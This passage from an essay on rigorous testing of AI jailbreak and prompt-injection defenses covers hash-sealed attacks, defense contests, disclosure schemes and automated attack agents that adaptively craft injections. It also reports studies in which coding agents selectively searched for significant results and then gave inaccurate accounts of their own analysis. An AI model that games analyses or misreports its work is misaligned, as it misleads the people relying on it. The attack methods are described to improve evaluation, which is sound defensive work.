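Attackers can seal an attack without a third party by publishing a hash of it, the same kind of fingerprint that can identify a frozen defense. They compute

c = H(r ‖ a)

where a is the attack, r is a long random number, ‖ means that the two are joined end to end, and H is a standard hash function such as SHA-256. They publish c and keep a and r secret. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from c to the attack, and the attackers can't feasibly find a different attack that gives the same c. The random number is needed because many jailbreaks are already public. Without it, the designers could hash every jailbreak they know and look for a match.

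A full test has five steps:

1. **Commit.** The attackers hash each attack separately and publish the complete list of hashes with a date.
2. **Freeze.** The designers publish a hash of the defense's code, weights and settings.
3. **Reveal.** The attackers release the attacks and the random numbers, and anyone can recompute the hashes to check that nothing has changed.
4. **Run.** Testers run every attack on the frozen defense, and on the same system without the defense.
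5. **Publish.** The testers report a result for every hash on the list and name any attack that the attackers did not reveal.

The number of hashes has to be public because testers could otherwise choose which attacks to reveal. Suppose a tester who is friendly with the designers seals 100 attacks, tries them privately on the frozen defense and finds that 40 work. The tester then reveals only the other 60. Each has a genuine date and a matching hash, so the defense seems to have stopped every attack. If readers know that there were 100 hashes, they can ask about the missing 40. A hostile tester could instead reveal only the 40 that worked and report a success rate of 100%. Those attacks would still refute a claim that no attack works, but the true success rate would be 40%.

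The same trick works with sealed predictions. Someone who files 1,024 of them, one for each possible combination of ten yes-or-no outcomes, will have a perfect forecast to reveal. A registry would also have to check who is filing, since one person could use several names.

A hash doesn't show that an attack is any good, or that the attackers kept it from the designers. If the defended model runs on a company's servers, outsiders can't confirm that it is the version the company hashed. Attackers should not publish a jailbreak that produces weapons instructions, so they would have to reveal it only to a tester, who would check it against the public hash.

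Hashes can also protect the answers to a test. In a design called a hashmark, a benchmark's creators publish each question with a hash of the correct answer, so that developers can check a model's answers without receiving a list of dangerous facts. This works poorly for short answers, because anyone can hash likely answers until one matches.

### What sealed attacks can detect

Sealed attacks are a good way to expose a defense that its designers tuned to known attacks. Suppose public and sealed attacks both succeed 60% of the time on an undefended model. If a defense cuts the success rate to 2% for public attacks but only to 35% for sealed ones, much of its apparent strength comes from tuning to the public attacks.

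*DARWIN* (2026), which trains an attacking model and a guard model against each other, includes a similar test. The researchers kept whole families of attacks out of the training of every method they compared, then tested the frozen guard with 30 strategies from those families on 100 harmful requests. Holding out a family is stricter than holding out single prompts, which may share a template with prompts in the training data. But the same team built the guard and chose which families to hold out, so readers have to trust that it kept the two tasks separate.

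The attacks in that test also did not adapt to the guard's replies, and keeping an attack secret does not make it stronger. MELON stopped every fixed attack but not an adaptive search, so it could have scored perfectly again on a sealed set of similar fixed attacks.

Sealed attacks also go out of date. When the security company Gray Swan opened its public jailbreak contests in September 2024, most AI products were chatbots. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said that skilled contestants could usually break even the best-protected ones within about a day. Companies now deploy agents that browse the web and take actions, and chatbot jailbreaks sealed in 2024 would test little of that. Opening a sealed set also uses it up, because designers can then train on it. An organization with a large pool, such as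 the 1,500 attacks behind *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), could seal it in batches and open one at a time.

If the designers freeze their defense first, they can't tune it to later attacks, so there is much less reason to seal the attacks. The attackers can then study the defense and adapt. Sealed attacks are more useful for comparing many defenses quickly on equal terms, or for testing a service whose developer will not stop updating it.

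### A prize for 90 days unbroken

The most carefully designed frozen-defense contest was the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge, which researchers at Google Brain and OpenAI announced in September 2018. Each defense had to tell birds from bicycles. It could decline to answer, but it had to be right on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images. Attackers received the code and the trained model and could submit any image. A defense was broken if it confidently gave the wrong label to even one image that every human judge agreed was clearly a bird or clearly a bicycle.

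*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest that would split the prize money equally between attackers and defenders. Every few weeks a review board would "stake" the most promising defenses by attaching a small prize for whoever broke them first. The first staked defense to last 90 days would win the defenders' half. The organizers would publish the attacks every week, and any new defense would have to withstand all earlier attacks. People connected with the contest could enter but could not win money.

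Designers whom the board passed over could stake their own defense by putting up the attackers' prize themselves. They would get the money back if nobody broke it. This looks like a good way to make designers back their claims, but it depends on the amounts. If the designers put up S, stand to win D, and think there is a probability q that someone will break the defense, staking pays on average when

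(1 − q)D > qS

With a stake of $1,000 and a prize of $10,000, designers can expect to profit even if they believe their defense has a 90% chance of breaking. To attract only designers who are at least 90% confident that their defense will hold, the stake would have to be nine times the prize.

Before the main contest, the organizers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks. They expected entrants to beat these attacks without solving the real problem, and wrote a sham defense in a few lines of code to show how. It added random noise to each image and rounded the model's output to 0 or 1. This completely stopped two of the three attacks, although the model was no better at recognizing birds.

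Brown and Olsson (2018), in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, promised to open the full contest once someone had conclusively beaten the fixed attacks. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a defense that scored 100% against all three attacks. In November 2025, the project's page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, still said that the organizers were checking the entry and preparing to launch. The project's code was last changed in September 2020, according to Good First Issue's *unrestricted-adversarial-examples*. The full contest seems never to have opened, which would mean no defense faced the 90-day test.

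### Contests that took place

Other organizers did get designers and attackers to compete. AIcrowd's image contest, *NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge Untargeted Attack Track* (2018), froze the leading models for two weeks at a time. This gave attackers a stable target while designers worked on their next version.

Two years later, Microsoft (2020) sponsored a contest for programs that detect malicious software. Designers had until July 23 to submit a detector, which had to catch real malware without too many false alarms. From August 6, attackers altered malicious files to get them past the detectors. The attackers could see only each detector's verdict, and the altered files still had to work.

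The competition received only two valid detectors, and the organizers added a third whose workings were public. About 60 people registered, and five got past at least one detector, according to CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020). The winning team's paper, *Against All Odds* (2020), describes its detector as having resisted a variety of attacks from independent attackers. But the winning attackers, Fabrício Ceschin and Marcus Botacin, got past all three detectors. The winning detector placed first by beating one other entry, which is much weaker evidence than 90 days unbroken would have been.

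The contest had two other flaws. Ceschin and Botacin had designed the second detector themselves, so they already knew how one of their targets worked. For the last five days, a bug in the organizers' scoring program also let it accept altered files that no longer worked. The organizers named the wrong winner and discovered the error only after he sent in the required description of his method. An independent referee can make mistakes too, and in this case publishing the attacks exposed them.

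CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) reports that attackers in the 2021 contest submitted almost 90,000 files and that the best detectors let through less than 0.2%. A rate that low can still include many successful attacks, since 0.2% of 90,000 is 180 files. The percentage also falls whenever attackers make more failed attempts, so someone who takes 500 tries to produce one working piece of malware has a success rate of only 0.2%.

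*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) describes a contest in which designers tried to stop a language model from revealing a secret in its instructions. They submitted 72 defenses, and the organizers accepted 44 after checking that the model was still useful. Contestants then held 137,063 chats with the defended models, or about 3,100 per defense, and broke all 44 at least once. A team that had tested its own defense with a few hundred chats could easily have missed the attack that broke it.

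Releasing a model's weights automatically freezes the model, because the developer can't change copies that people have already downloaded. OpenAI used this in August 2025, when it offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new kinds of flaws in two open-weight models. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* (Weedon, 2025) describes the contest, which ran on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions.

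### A government referee

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried a more formal separation of roles in a four-year program. Under the program's rules, set out in *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), an organization funded to build defenses could not also build the system for testing them. A separate government evaluator would design and run the tests.

DARPA also set numerical targets in advance. Let N be the undefended model's accuracy without an attack, P its accuracy under attack, and M the accuracy under attack with the new defense. The main score was the share of the lost accuracy that the defense restored:

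(M − P) / (N − P)

If an attack cuts a model's accuracy from 90% to 10% and a defense brings it back to 50%, the score is 0.5. Defenses had to score above 0.3 in the first phase, 0.7 in the second and 0.95 in the third. In this example, the last target requires an accuracy above 86%. DARPA warned that a simpler measure, N − M, was easy to game with a weak attack. The chosen score is harder to game because the attack has to substantially lower the undefended model's accuracy, but an attack that isn't designed to beat the defense can still do that.

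The targets were ambitious. The most robust model for small color photographs in the RobustBench catalog would score about 0.76 if the attack cut an undefended model's accuracy to zero. This comparison is rough because GARD's own tests were to use larger images, sound, video and physical objects such as stickers on street signs.

The attacks were not sealed. The program would use only published attacks from a list the government set in advance, and defenders would have "ample notice" of the test scenarios. Researchers in the program were not supposed to invent new attacks. The testers would adapt published ones to each scenario, but the rules did not ask them to design an attack against each defense. GARD therefore had an independent referee and fixed targets, but its rules did not require the kind of tailored attack that had broken most earlier defenses.

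The Pentagon requested $10 million for the program in fiscal 2024, when it planned to wind it down. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) quotes a DARPA official, Matt Turek, as saying that the program had built state-of-the-art defenses and passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office, but he gave no scores against the targets. The program's more lasting product may be its public testing software. DARPA (2021) also describes a collection of "test dummies" from Google, which are defenses with known flaws that researchers can practice finding.

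### The example of encryption

GARD's manager at the time, Bruce Draper, said he wanted to copy cryptographers' openness to attack. Their best-known success is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology called for designs in 1997 and published the 15 that qualified. Cryptographers, including the rival designers, attacked them in public, and in 2000 the institute chose a Belgian design from five finalists. In *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini (2022) called AES "basically perfect" and complained that after a similar number of years his own field was still publishing defenses that undergraduates could break.

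The contest's rules explain only part of the difference. Cryptographers consider a cipher weakened once someone finds any attack faster than trying every key, even an impractical one. They therefore often get years of warning before a practical attack, and designers can leave a safety margin. AI defenses tend to fail without warning. It is also easier to define what a cipher must do than what counts as a harmful answer.

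Even in cryptography, surviving a public contest doesn't prove that a method is secure. An encryption method called SIKE lasted nearly five years in a later contest run by the same institute. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in about an hour on a single processor core, using mathematics that its designers had not thought relevant.

### A trusted body with both secrets

Some tests can't be public, because the attacks are dangerous or the model is a trade secret. One informal proposal, from an online discussion about AI evaluation, is an organization that works like an escrow company. Evaluators would send it their private test, and a developer would send it a copy of its model. The organization would run the test on secure computers, report the score, and then prove that it had deleted the test and the model.

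Proving deletion is difficult, so a simpler version would rely on strict confidentiality agreements. Moving the model is also difficult, because a large model runs on equipment that the developer has built around it, and the developer would be reluctant to let the weights leave the building. The test could instead run at the developer's data center, where an outside inspector would watch and make sure that the test and the logs are deleted. This would protect the weights better than it would protect the attacks, since the attacks would run on the developer's own machines.

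Competitions with hidden test data already work in a similar but less secure way. Entrants submit a model, and the organizers return a score on data the entrants never see. But the scores leak information, because an entrant who can resubmit many times can keep whatever changes raise the score. In 2015, the organizers of the ImageNet image recognition contest barred a team from the Chinese company Baidu for using extra accounts to get around the submission limit. An escrow body that lets designers revise a defense after each score would have the same problem, so it should allow one test per frozen version or use new attacks each time.

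The body's own tests may also be wrong, as the malware contest showed. It could catch such errors by paying people to look for them. AI Village, a group of AI security enthusiasts, offers bounties at its *Generative Red Team 3* event for showing that an evaluation is incomplete or contains mistakes. The organizers chose this format after contestants at their previous event relied on evaluations that turned out to be faulty.

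### Reporting jailbreaks to companies

A more developed plan for a trusted third party concerns jailbreaks that outsiders find in commercial models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that these outsiders often have nowhere safe to report what they find. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any formal reporting process. To report jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, researchers had to be accepted into a bounty program and sign an agreement that barred them from discussing their findings. Anthropic's restriction applied even after the company had fixed the problem. The companies also graded the reports themselves, using rules the researchers could not see.

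Barton-Cooper tried to report a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025. He sent evidence that its model would give step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that companies stay silent partly because they fear lawsuits, since a written record that they knew of a danger could help someone sue them later.

They propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports all year, grade them by a published standard, tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and let the finder publish after a limited period for repairs. It would also pay rewards from developers' contributions and publish figures on how many jailbreaks it receives and how long each company takes to fix them. They base the proposal on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for ordinary software flaws since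 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into that center's process.

Google objects that jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines and don't suit this kind of program. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also point to Anthropic's recent program for cyberattack jailbreaks, which doesn't pay people but requires no confidentiality agreement and lets them publish once they have agreed on the timing. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, so he knows the problem well but also works in the field that a clearinghouse would support.

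A clearinghouse could supply attacks for sealed tests, since it would hold many that most designers had never seen. But keeping a working jailbreak secret to test the next defense would conflict with its main purpose, because users of current models would remain exposed in the meantime. It could avoid this conflict by reporting each jailbreak immediately and sealing new variations on it. Testing defenses against those variations would show whether a company had fixed the underlying weakness or just blocked the reported example.

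### What an unclaimed prize proves

An unclaimed prize for breaking a defense is persuasive only if capable people tried hard to win it. Before publishing *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype of its jailbreak filters. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. Together, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and nobody succeeded.

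Willison (2025) was disappointed by this definition, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed a worrying gap. Someone who got nine answers would not have won the prize. The prize was also modest, since one full award of $15,000 would have come to about $5 for each hour the group spent. The result is therefore good evidence about enthusiasts, but weaker evidence about professionals, who can earn more elsewhere, or criminals, who could sell a jailbreak.

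Anthropic then opened a newer version to the public from February 3 to 10, 2025, with eight questions. This version raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by only 0.38 percentage points (The Decoder, 2025), whereas the prototype had refused far too many. Anthropic later announced that four people had got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The two versions differed, so the second result doesn't show that the first was wrong. But anyone who took the unclaimed prize as proof that the method was secure would have had to change their mind within days.

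Reports of such contests are more useful if they state how much effort the attackers made as well as whether anyone claimed the prize. When DARPA invited hackers to attack new secure computer hardware, 580 researchers spent 13,000 hours and found ten flaws, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Darpa Hacks Its Secure Hardware, Fends Off Most Attacks*. That is an average of one flaw for every 1,300 hours, which a buyer can compare with the time an attacker might spend.

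The developers under test often pay for the contest. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes for the prompt injection contest that Gray Swan launched in October 2026. The prizes give attackers more reason to try, but a company that depends on these sponsors may hesitate to embarrass them. Gray Swan also runs private contests in which participants sign confidentiality agreements, so the public may never learn of failures found in them. Fixing the rules and a publication date before the contest, and having a third party hold the money, would reduce the sponsors' influence.

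Money alone may not attract enough skilled attackers. Kahn reports that the best contestant on Gray Swan's original platform was a Melbourne lawyer with a talent for tricking chatbots. Attacking agents takes more technical knowledge, and Fredrikson said fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The company's online community has about 15,000 members, but he thinks it would be shrinking without a lot of work to keep them interested.

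Organizers can test their contestants with the positive control that Kaur recommends. They would include a defense with a known but unpublicized flaw, similar to GARD's test dummies, and offer the same prize for breaking it as for breaking the other defenses.

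## What could stop these remedies from working in machine learning

Reviewing a study's plan or independently attacking a defense takes time and skilled people, and machine learning is short of both. Preregistering a plan without review takes less of each, but does little good unless someone compares the plan with the finished paper. Other sciences adopted preregistration despite similar problems, so an obstacle will stop these remedies only if researchers can't get around it with reasonable effort.

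### Speed

Two rounds of review don't fit a conference with a single deadline. Gundersen suggested that conferences with several review cycles could accept a plan in one cycle and the finished paper in a later one, though he expected pressure on authors to finish before the last cycle. A journal without deadlines, such as *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), avoids that pressure. Authors can already present some TMLR papers at NeurIPS, so if TMLR agreed to accept plans, a registered report on a defense could be presented there too.

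Gundersen also thought that quick publication matters more than rigorous testing for a novel idea, because the idea stops being novel once another team proposes it. A defense paper, though, claims both that its method is new and that the method stops attacks. A team could publish the method immediately to show that it was first, then add the attack success rate after a registered test. But the first version would have no impressive result to show reviewers.

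Commercial models change even faster than conferences. Six eligible models came out in the few months after Thomas and colleagues registered their study of data labeling. Under their template, researchers state in advance what they will do if a developer withdraws a model or too many of its answers are unusable. This adds only a few sentences to a plan.

Attacks also go out of date. In a Google DeepMind report, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) write that fixed prompt injections had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. By fall 2026, most of the simpler adaptive attacks had stopped working too. A plan that names particular attacks could therefore be useless within a year, which is another reason to register the attacker's budget and access instead.

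### Little reward for a broken defense

Organizers of a long-running reproducibility challenge write in NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* that few researchers repeat other people's work because such studies score poorly on novelty, the field's usual measure of merit. The studies produce no new architecture, record or dataset. Researchers who break their own defense are even worse off, because they also lose the result they hoped to publish.

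Gundersen argues that a growing field will not correct this by itself. He cites John Ioannidis, who argued that findings in "hot" fields are less likely to be true, partly because competing teams rush to publish their most impressive positive results.

With preregistration alone, a team whose defense breaks can leave its plan in the registry and start another project without publishing the failure. Registered reports deal with this problem directly by guaranteeing publication.

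### Scher's registry

Scher's *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* proposed combining the two remedies for AI safety as a whole. Researchers would submit their plans to a registry in advance, and a linked journal would welcome negative and neutral results. Ideally, registering a plan would guarantee publication.

Scher expected two main benefits. Researchers could avoid repeating experiments that had already failed, and automated researchers might one day read thousands of small negative results, more than any person could, and use them to predict how AI systems will behave.

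Scher still concluded that the registry was probably not worth the cost, for several reasons:

- A failed experiment is almost no evidence unless the team was competent, so someone would have to check quality, and the people best able to do so may have better uses for their time.
- Some safety research is private and would never appear in the registry.
- The registry would need support from many researchers, who face the same pressure to publish positive results as everyone else.
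- Writing up negative results takes effort, which is hard to justify if colleagues don't respect the journal.

Scher preferred cheaper steps, such as small grants for writing up negative results and public support from well-known researchers.

The first objection is weaker for a registry limited to defenses. If an attack breaks a defense, anyone can rerun it to confirm that it works, so the attacker's competence matters mainly when the attack fails. A defense registry could therefore accept breaks after a quick check and use its experts only for claims that a defense held. It would also need far fewer participants, because a single conference or funder could require registration for the defenses it publishes or pays for. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro recommends that funders consider such a condition for experiments on AI agents, as they already do for clinical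 trials.

### Too few attackers and reviewers

The preprint server arXiv, where most machine learning papers first appear, shows how scarce expert attention has become. Its volunteer moderators check submissions far less closely than a reviewer would check an attack plan, and they still can't keep up. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports these figures for submissions in a single month:

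| Month | Submissions |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |

The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. Submissions in the AI category grew more than sixfold in those two years, according to Avasthi (2026), a critic of the server's response. The September 2026 papers also led to almost 9,000 support tickets, about one for every four or five submissions.

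That response was a limit of two submissions per person per month from October 1, which Boboris called a stopgap while the staff improve their tools and procedures. The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expected members of large collaborations to take turns submitting. In October the server received 42,152 papers, another record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short to judge the policy, and the total might have risen further without it.

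SocArXiv, a smaller server for social science, went further and turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, partly to relieve its moderators, according to its director (Cohen, 2026).

Avasthi objects that the amount of science on the record now depends on how much time volunteers have, not on how much science people are doing. Registered reports would depend even more on volunteers' time. Suppose one in a thousand of the September submissions proposed a defense, and each plan needed two experts for two days. Reviewing about 40 plans would take 160 working days a month, or eight people working full time. The field could afford to pay them, but it probably could not find enough volunteers who know how to break defenses.

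The limit may also discourage useful work. Someone who breaks many defenses, one at a time, can post only two short papers a month and would have to combine the rest.

### Enforcement

A rule at arXiv against careless AI-written papers shows how hard it is to enforce standards at this scale. Authors who submit unchecked output from a language model risk a year's suspension, but only if there is "incontrovertible evidence" (CERN Courier, 2026). Such evidence includes citations of papers that don't exist and leftover notes from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. The rule catches authors who didn't read their own paper, but not those who removed these signs before submitting. A critic quoted in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) doubted that arXiv's staff could police so many submissions.

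Comparing plans with papers is also slow, as Goldacre and colleagues found with medical trials. Language models could now do much of the comparison, but they need more than the finished paper. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, had a language model look for methodological flaws in research done by AI systems. Its verdicts were right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. A venue that wants to enforce registered plans should therefore require the logs and code too. Even then, the model would be wrong about a quarter of the time, so it could only pick out papers for a person to check.

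### Secret defenses and dangerous attacks

Companies keep many of their defenses secret and change them without notice. Kurakin and colleagues tested four versions of Google's Gemini with the protections outside the model switched off, which outsiders can't do. Their results therefore describe the models, not the products people use. Outsiders can test the products but can't stop companies from changing them during a study.

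Even if a company lets a third party test a fixed version, the result soon goes out of date when the product changes every week. The company could register a recurring test that keeps the same terms each time but uses fresh attacks, and promise to publish every score. Readers would learn how well the company usually protects its product, though not how secure this week's version is.

Scher raised a different concern, that researchers should not have to publish a dangerous result just because they promised to. If a team registers a study and then doesn't publish it, others could infer that the team found something dangerous. A journal can reduce this risk by promising to publish the attack's success rate and the effort it took, but not the attack itself.

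Researchers can also test a defense against attacks with harmless goals. Kurakin and colleagues built 100 scenarios in which planted text instructs an assistant to take an unrelated action. In one, a user books a tutoring session and the text tells the assistant to record someone's vital signs. The attack succeeds only if the assistant uses the right tool with almost exactly the right details. Harmless goals make the results safer to publish, but the results may not carry over to harmful goals, because a model that obeys a harmless planted instruction might still refuse a harmful one.

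An attack method can be dangerous even when the test goals are harmless. Kurakin and colleagues note that most teams withhold their adaptive attack programs for fear of misuse, so nobody else can use them to test new models. They name Siren as the only one that others can reproduce, and it rarely succeeded even against older models. They overlook AutoDojo, an adaptive attack program that another team had released in June 2026, but the problem they describe is real. A third party could hold the withheld programs and run them against each new model.

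### AI agents that find what researchers want

AI agents make it much easier to search for a good result and hide the search. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding." The agents reported a statistically significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. A valid test would produce one about 5% of the time.

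The agents' accounts of their own work were unreliable. Some had chosen analyses based on the results but denied it. One tried to limit its search, yet was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant. Some also tried to correct for the number of analyses they had run, but this did not solve the problem because the data had influenced which analyses they counted.

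An agent does have one advantage over a human researcher, which is that someone else can reset it and run it again. Gunsilius and colleagues rerun the agent on parts of the data and calculate

λ = P(agent chooses this analysis, given a result this good) / P(agent chooses this analysis)

If there is no real effect, a p-value of p or lower should occur with probability p. By Bayes' rule, that probability becomes λp once the agent has chosen the analysis, where λ is how many times as likely the agent is to choose that analysis when the result looks that good as it is overall. If an agent reports p = 0.03 and λ is 2, the corrected p-value is 0.06, which is no longer significant. In simulations, this correction brought the rate of false findings close to 5%. But it assumes the researcher gave the agent one fixed prompt, so it can't detect someone who tried ten prompts and kept the best.

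Ordinary records may not show every comparison that was tried, either. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that a typical automated research system keeps no record of the comparisons it discards. Luo and colleagues found that the two systems they examined chose which experiments to report partly based on the experiments' scores on the test data. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites two case studies from 2026 in which the problem seemed to be selective reporting, not invented results.

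There is also evidence that agents can be honest. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports a review of all the code and model outputs behind two papers that agents had produced, which found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents started with more marketable claims and gave them up for negative results. Two papers are a small sample, and these agents had no instructions to produce a compelling finding from data that contained none.

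Some collaborators on that study complained that the agents had settled on a negative result too early. In a test of a defense, the same habit would help the defense's designers, because the negative result is that no attack worked, which is what they want.

Agents also make the paperwork easier to fake. After rehearsing in private, a team could have an agent write a convincing plan and a short list of earlier trials. Registering for the next model would limit what the team gains by faking. In the study by Thomas and colleagues, this approach still blocked at least 60% of false results when the researcher deliberately chose which setting to register. The figure could fall to 50% when all the models came from one company, as they would for a developer that tests a defense only on its own models.

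### AI agents that attack

Language models also make strong attacks easier to produce. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten prompt injection defenses on five models. Its attack starts with known injections, and the only feedback is whether each attempt succeeded. A language model uses these results to infer the type of defense and write a new injection, and the process repeats for a small number of rounds. On GPT-4o mini, a small model, five defenses had almost completely stopped the fixed attacks. The new attack got past all of them except Progent at least some of the time.

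The success rate against PIGuard rose from zero to 28%. Nasr and colleagues used a larger search and had much more success against the same filter on other models. An automated attack with a small search can therefore expose a false claim of near-perfect protection, but its success rate can still badly underestimate the risk.

Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user let the material the agent was reading determine what the agent did. A designer who tests only requests that specify the action will get a better score, so a registered plan should say how many requests of each kind the test will include.

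Kurakin and colleagues used several teams of agents to search for injections. Each team starts with a strategy, and its members test injections, share notes and look at the best attempts so far. The program saves successful attacks for later runs. People had nearly stopped finding injections that worked on recent Gemini models, but the agents still found them. More capable attacking models also did much better against every target.

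*Claudini* proposes making automated attack research the minimum standard for testing a defense. Its agents succeeded every time against a large version of Meta SecAlign, while the best earlier automated method succeeded 82% of the time. Most of the improvement came from combining and tuning known attacks, and the agents did much worse without a library of earlier methods. They would therefore be most useful for catching the mistake researchers have made most often, failing to try known attacks properly.

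But designers can use the same agents. If a team knows which attacking agent a conference will run, it can adjust its defense until that agent fails, as it could with AutoAttack. One solution is to apply the next-model rule to the attacker. The team would freeze its defense, and the conference would attack it with a more capable model released afterwards. Thomas and colleagues did not propose this, but the results of Kurakin and colleagues suggest that a stronger attacker would find weaknesses the team could not have found by testing its defense beforehand.

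### Open code and replication

Researchers could instead skip preregistration, publish their code and let others find the mistakes. The record largely supports this approach, since outsiders with better attacks, rather than registries, exposed most of the broken defenses. Better AI agents should make such checks faster and cheaper.

Machine learning has also begun to reward replication more. Joelle Pineau started the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge in 2018 as a small community experiment, and its 2026 edition is an official track at NeurIPS. It welcomes failed replications and studies that use AI to repeat published work. The track considers only papers that the journal TMLR has already accepted. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes this arrangement as an experiment. It recommends but does not require sharing code.

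Replication can confirm a wrong result, however. Anyone who repeated the original test of thermometer encoding, for example, would probably have measured the same misleading accuracy. The NeurIPS track accepts studies that test a claim's limits, so a paper with a stronger attack could qualify. But the track covers only claims published since 2025, which excludes Sabre and all the earlier image defenses.

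Relying on later attacks to expose weak defenses has other problems. Researchers choose which defenses to attack, so a defense may remain unbroken because nobody has tried to break it. A successful attack may also come late or go unnoticed, and outsiders can't rerun a defense that is secret or whose code no longer works.

Open code lets others find a stronger attack or a bug, while committing in advance to a frozen version and an exact claim makes clear what they have broken. A team that already publishes its code can add a hash and a one-page claim with almost no extra work.

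### Fatal obstacles and added costs

An obstacle is fatal to a remedy if the remedy can't do its main job while the obstacle remains. The table gives a judgment for each pair of obstacle and remedy.

| Obstacle | Preregistration | Registered report | Red-team escrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Small cost | Fatal at conferences with one deadline; a delay at journals | A delay while attackers work |
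| Little reward for broken defenses | Fatal to a complete record, since teams can drop the project | Largely solved | Small cost if the rules require publication |
| Too few experts | Small cost | Fatal if every defense needs expert review | High cost, which agents can reduce |
| Weak enforcement | Fatal if nobody checks the plan | Added work for reviewers | Small cost if the third party runs the test |
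| Secret or changing defenses | Fatal for outsiders testing a company's product | Fatal unless the company freezes a version | High cost, and the result covers one version |
| Dangerous findings | Small cost | Small cost if the journal can withhold the attack | Small cost |
| Cheap hidden trials by agents | Fatal unless the test includes something new | Added cost, since reviewers must ask for new attacks | Small cost if the attacks are independent |

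More of these problems are fatal to preregistration than to either of the other remedies, because it depends on the designers' honesty and on readers' willingness to check. But preregistration takes so little work that a team can combine it with either of the others. Registered reports are practical for a small number of important claims, such as those about a defense that a company plans to rely on, but not for every paper that proposes a filter.

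Escrow avoids most of the fatal problems because someone other than the designers controls the test. The independent attack takes the most work, but it is also where AI agents are reducing the work fastest. A third party would still need people to confirm the agents' successes and to judge whether a failed attack was a serious attempt.
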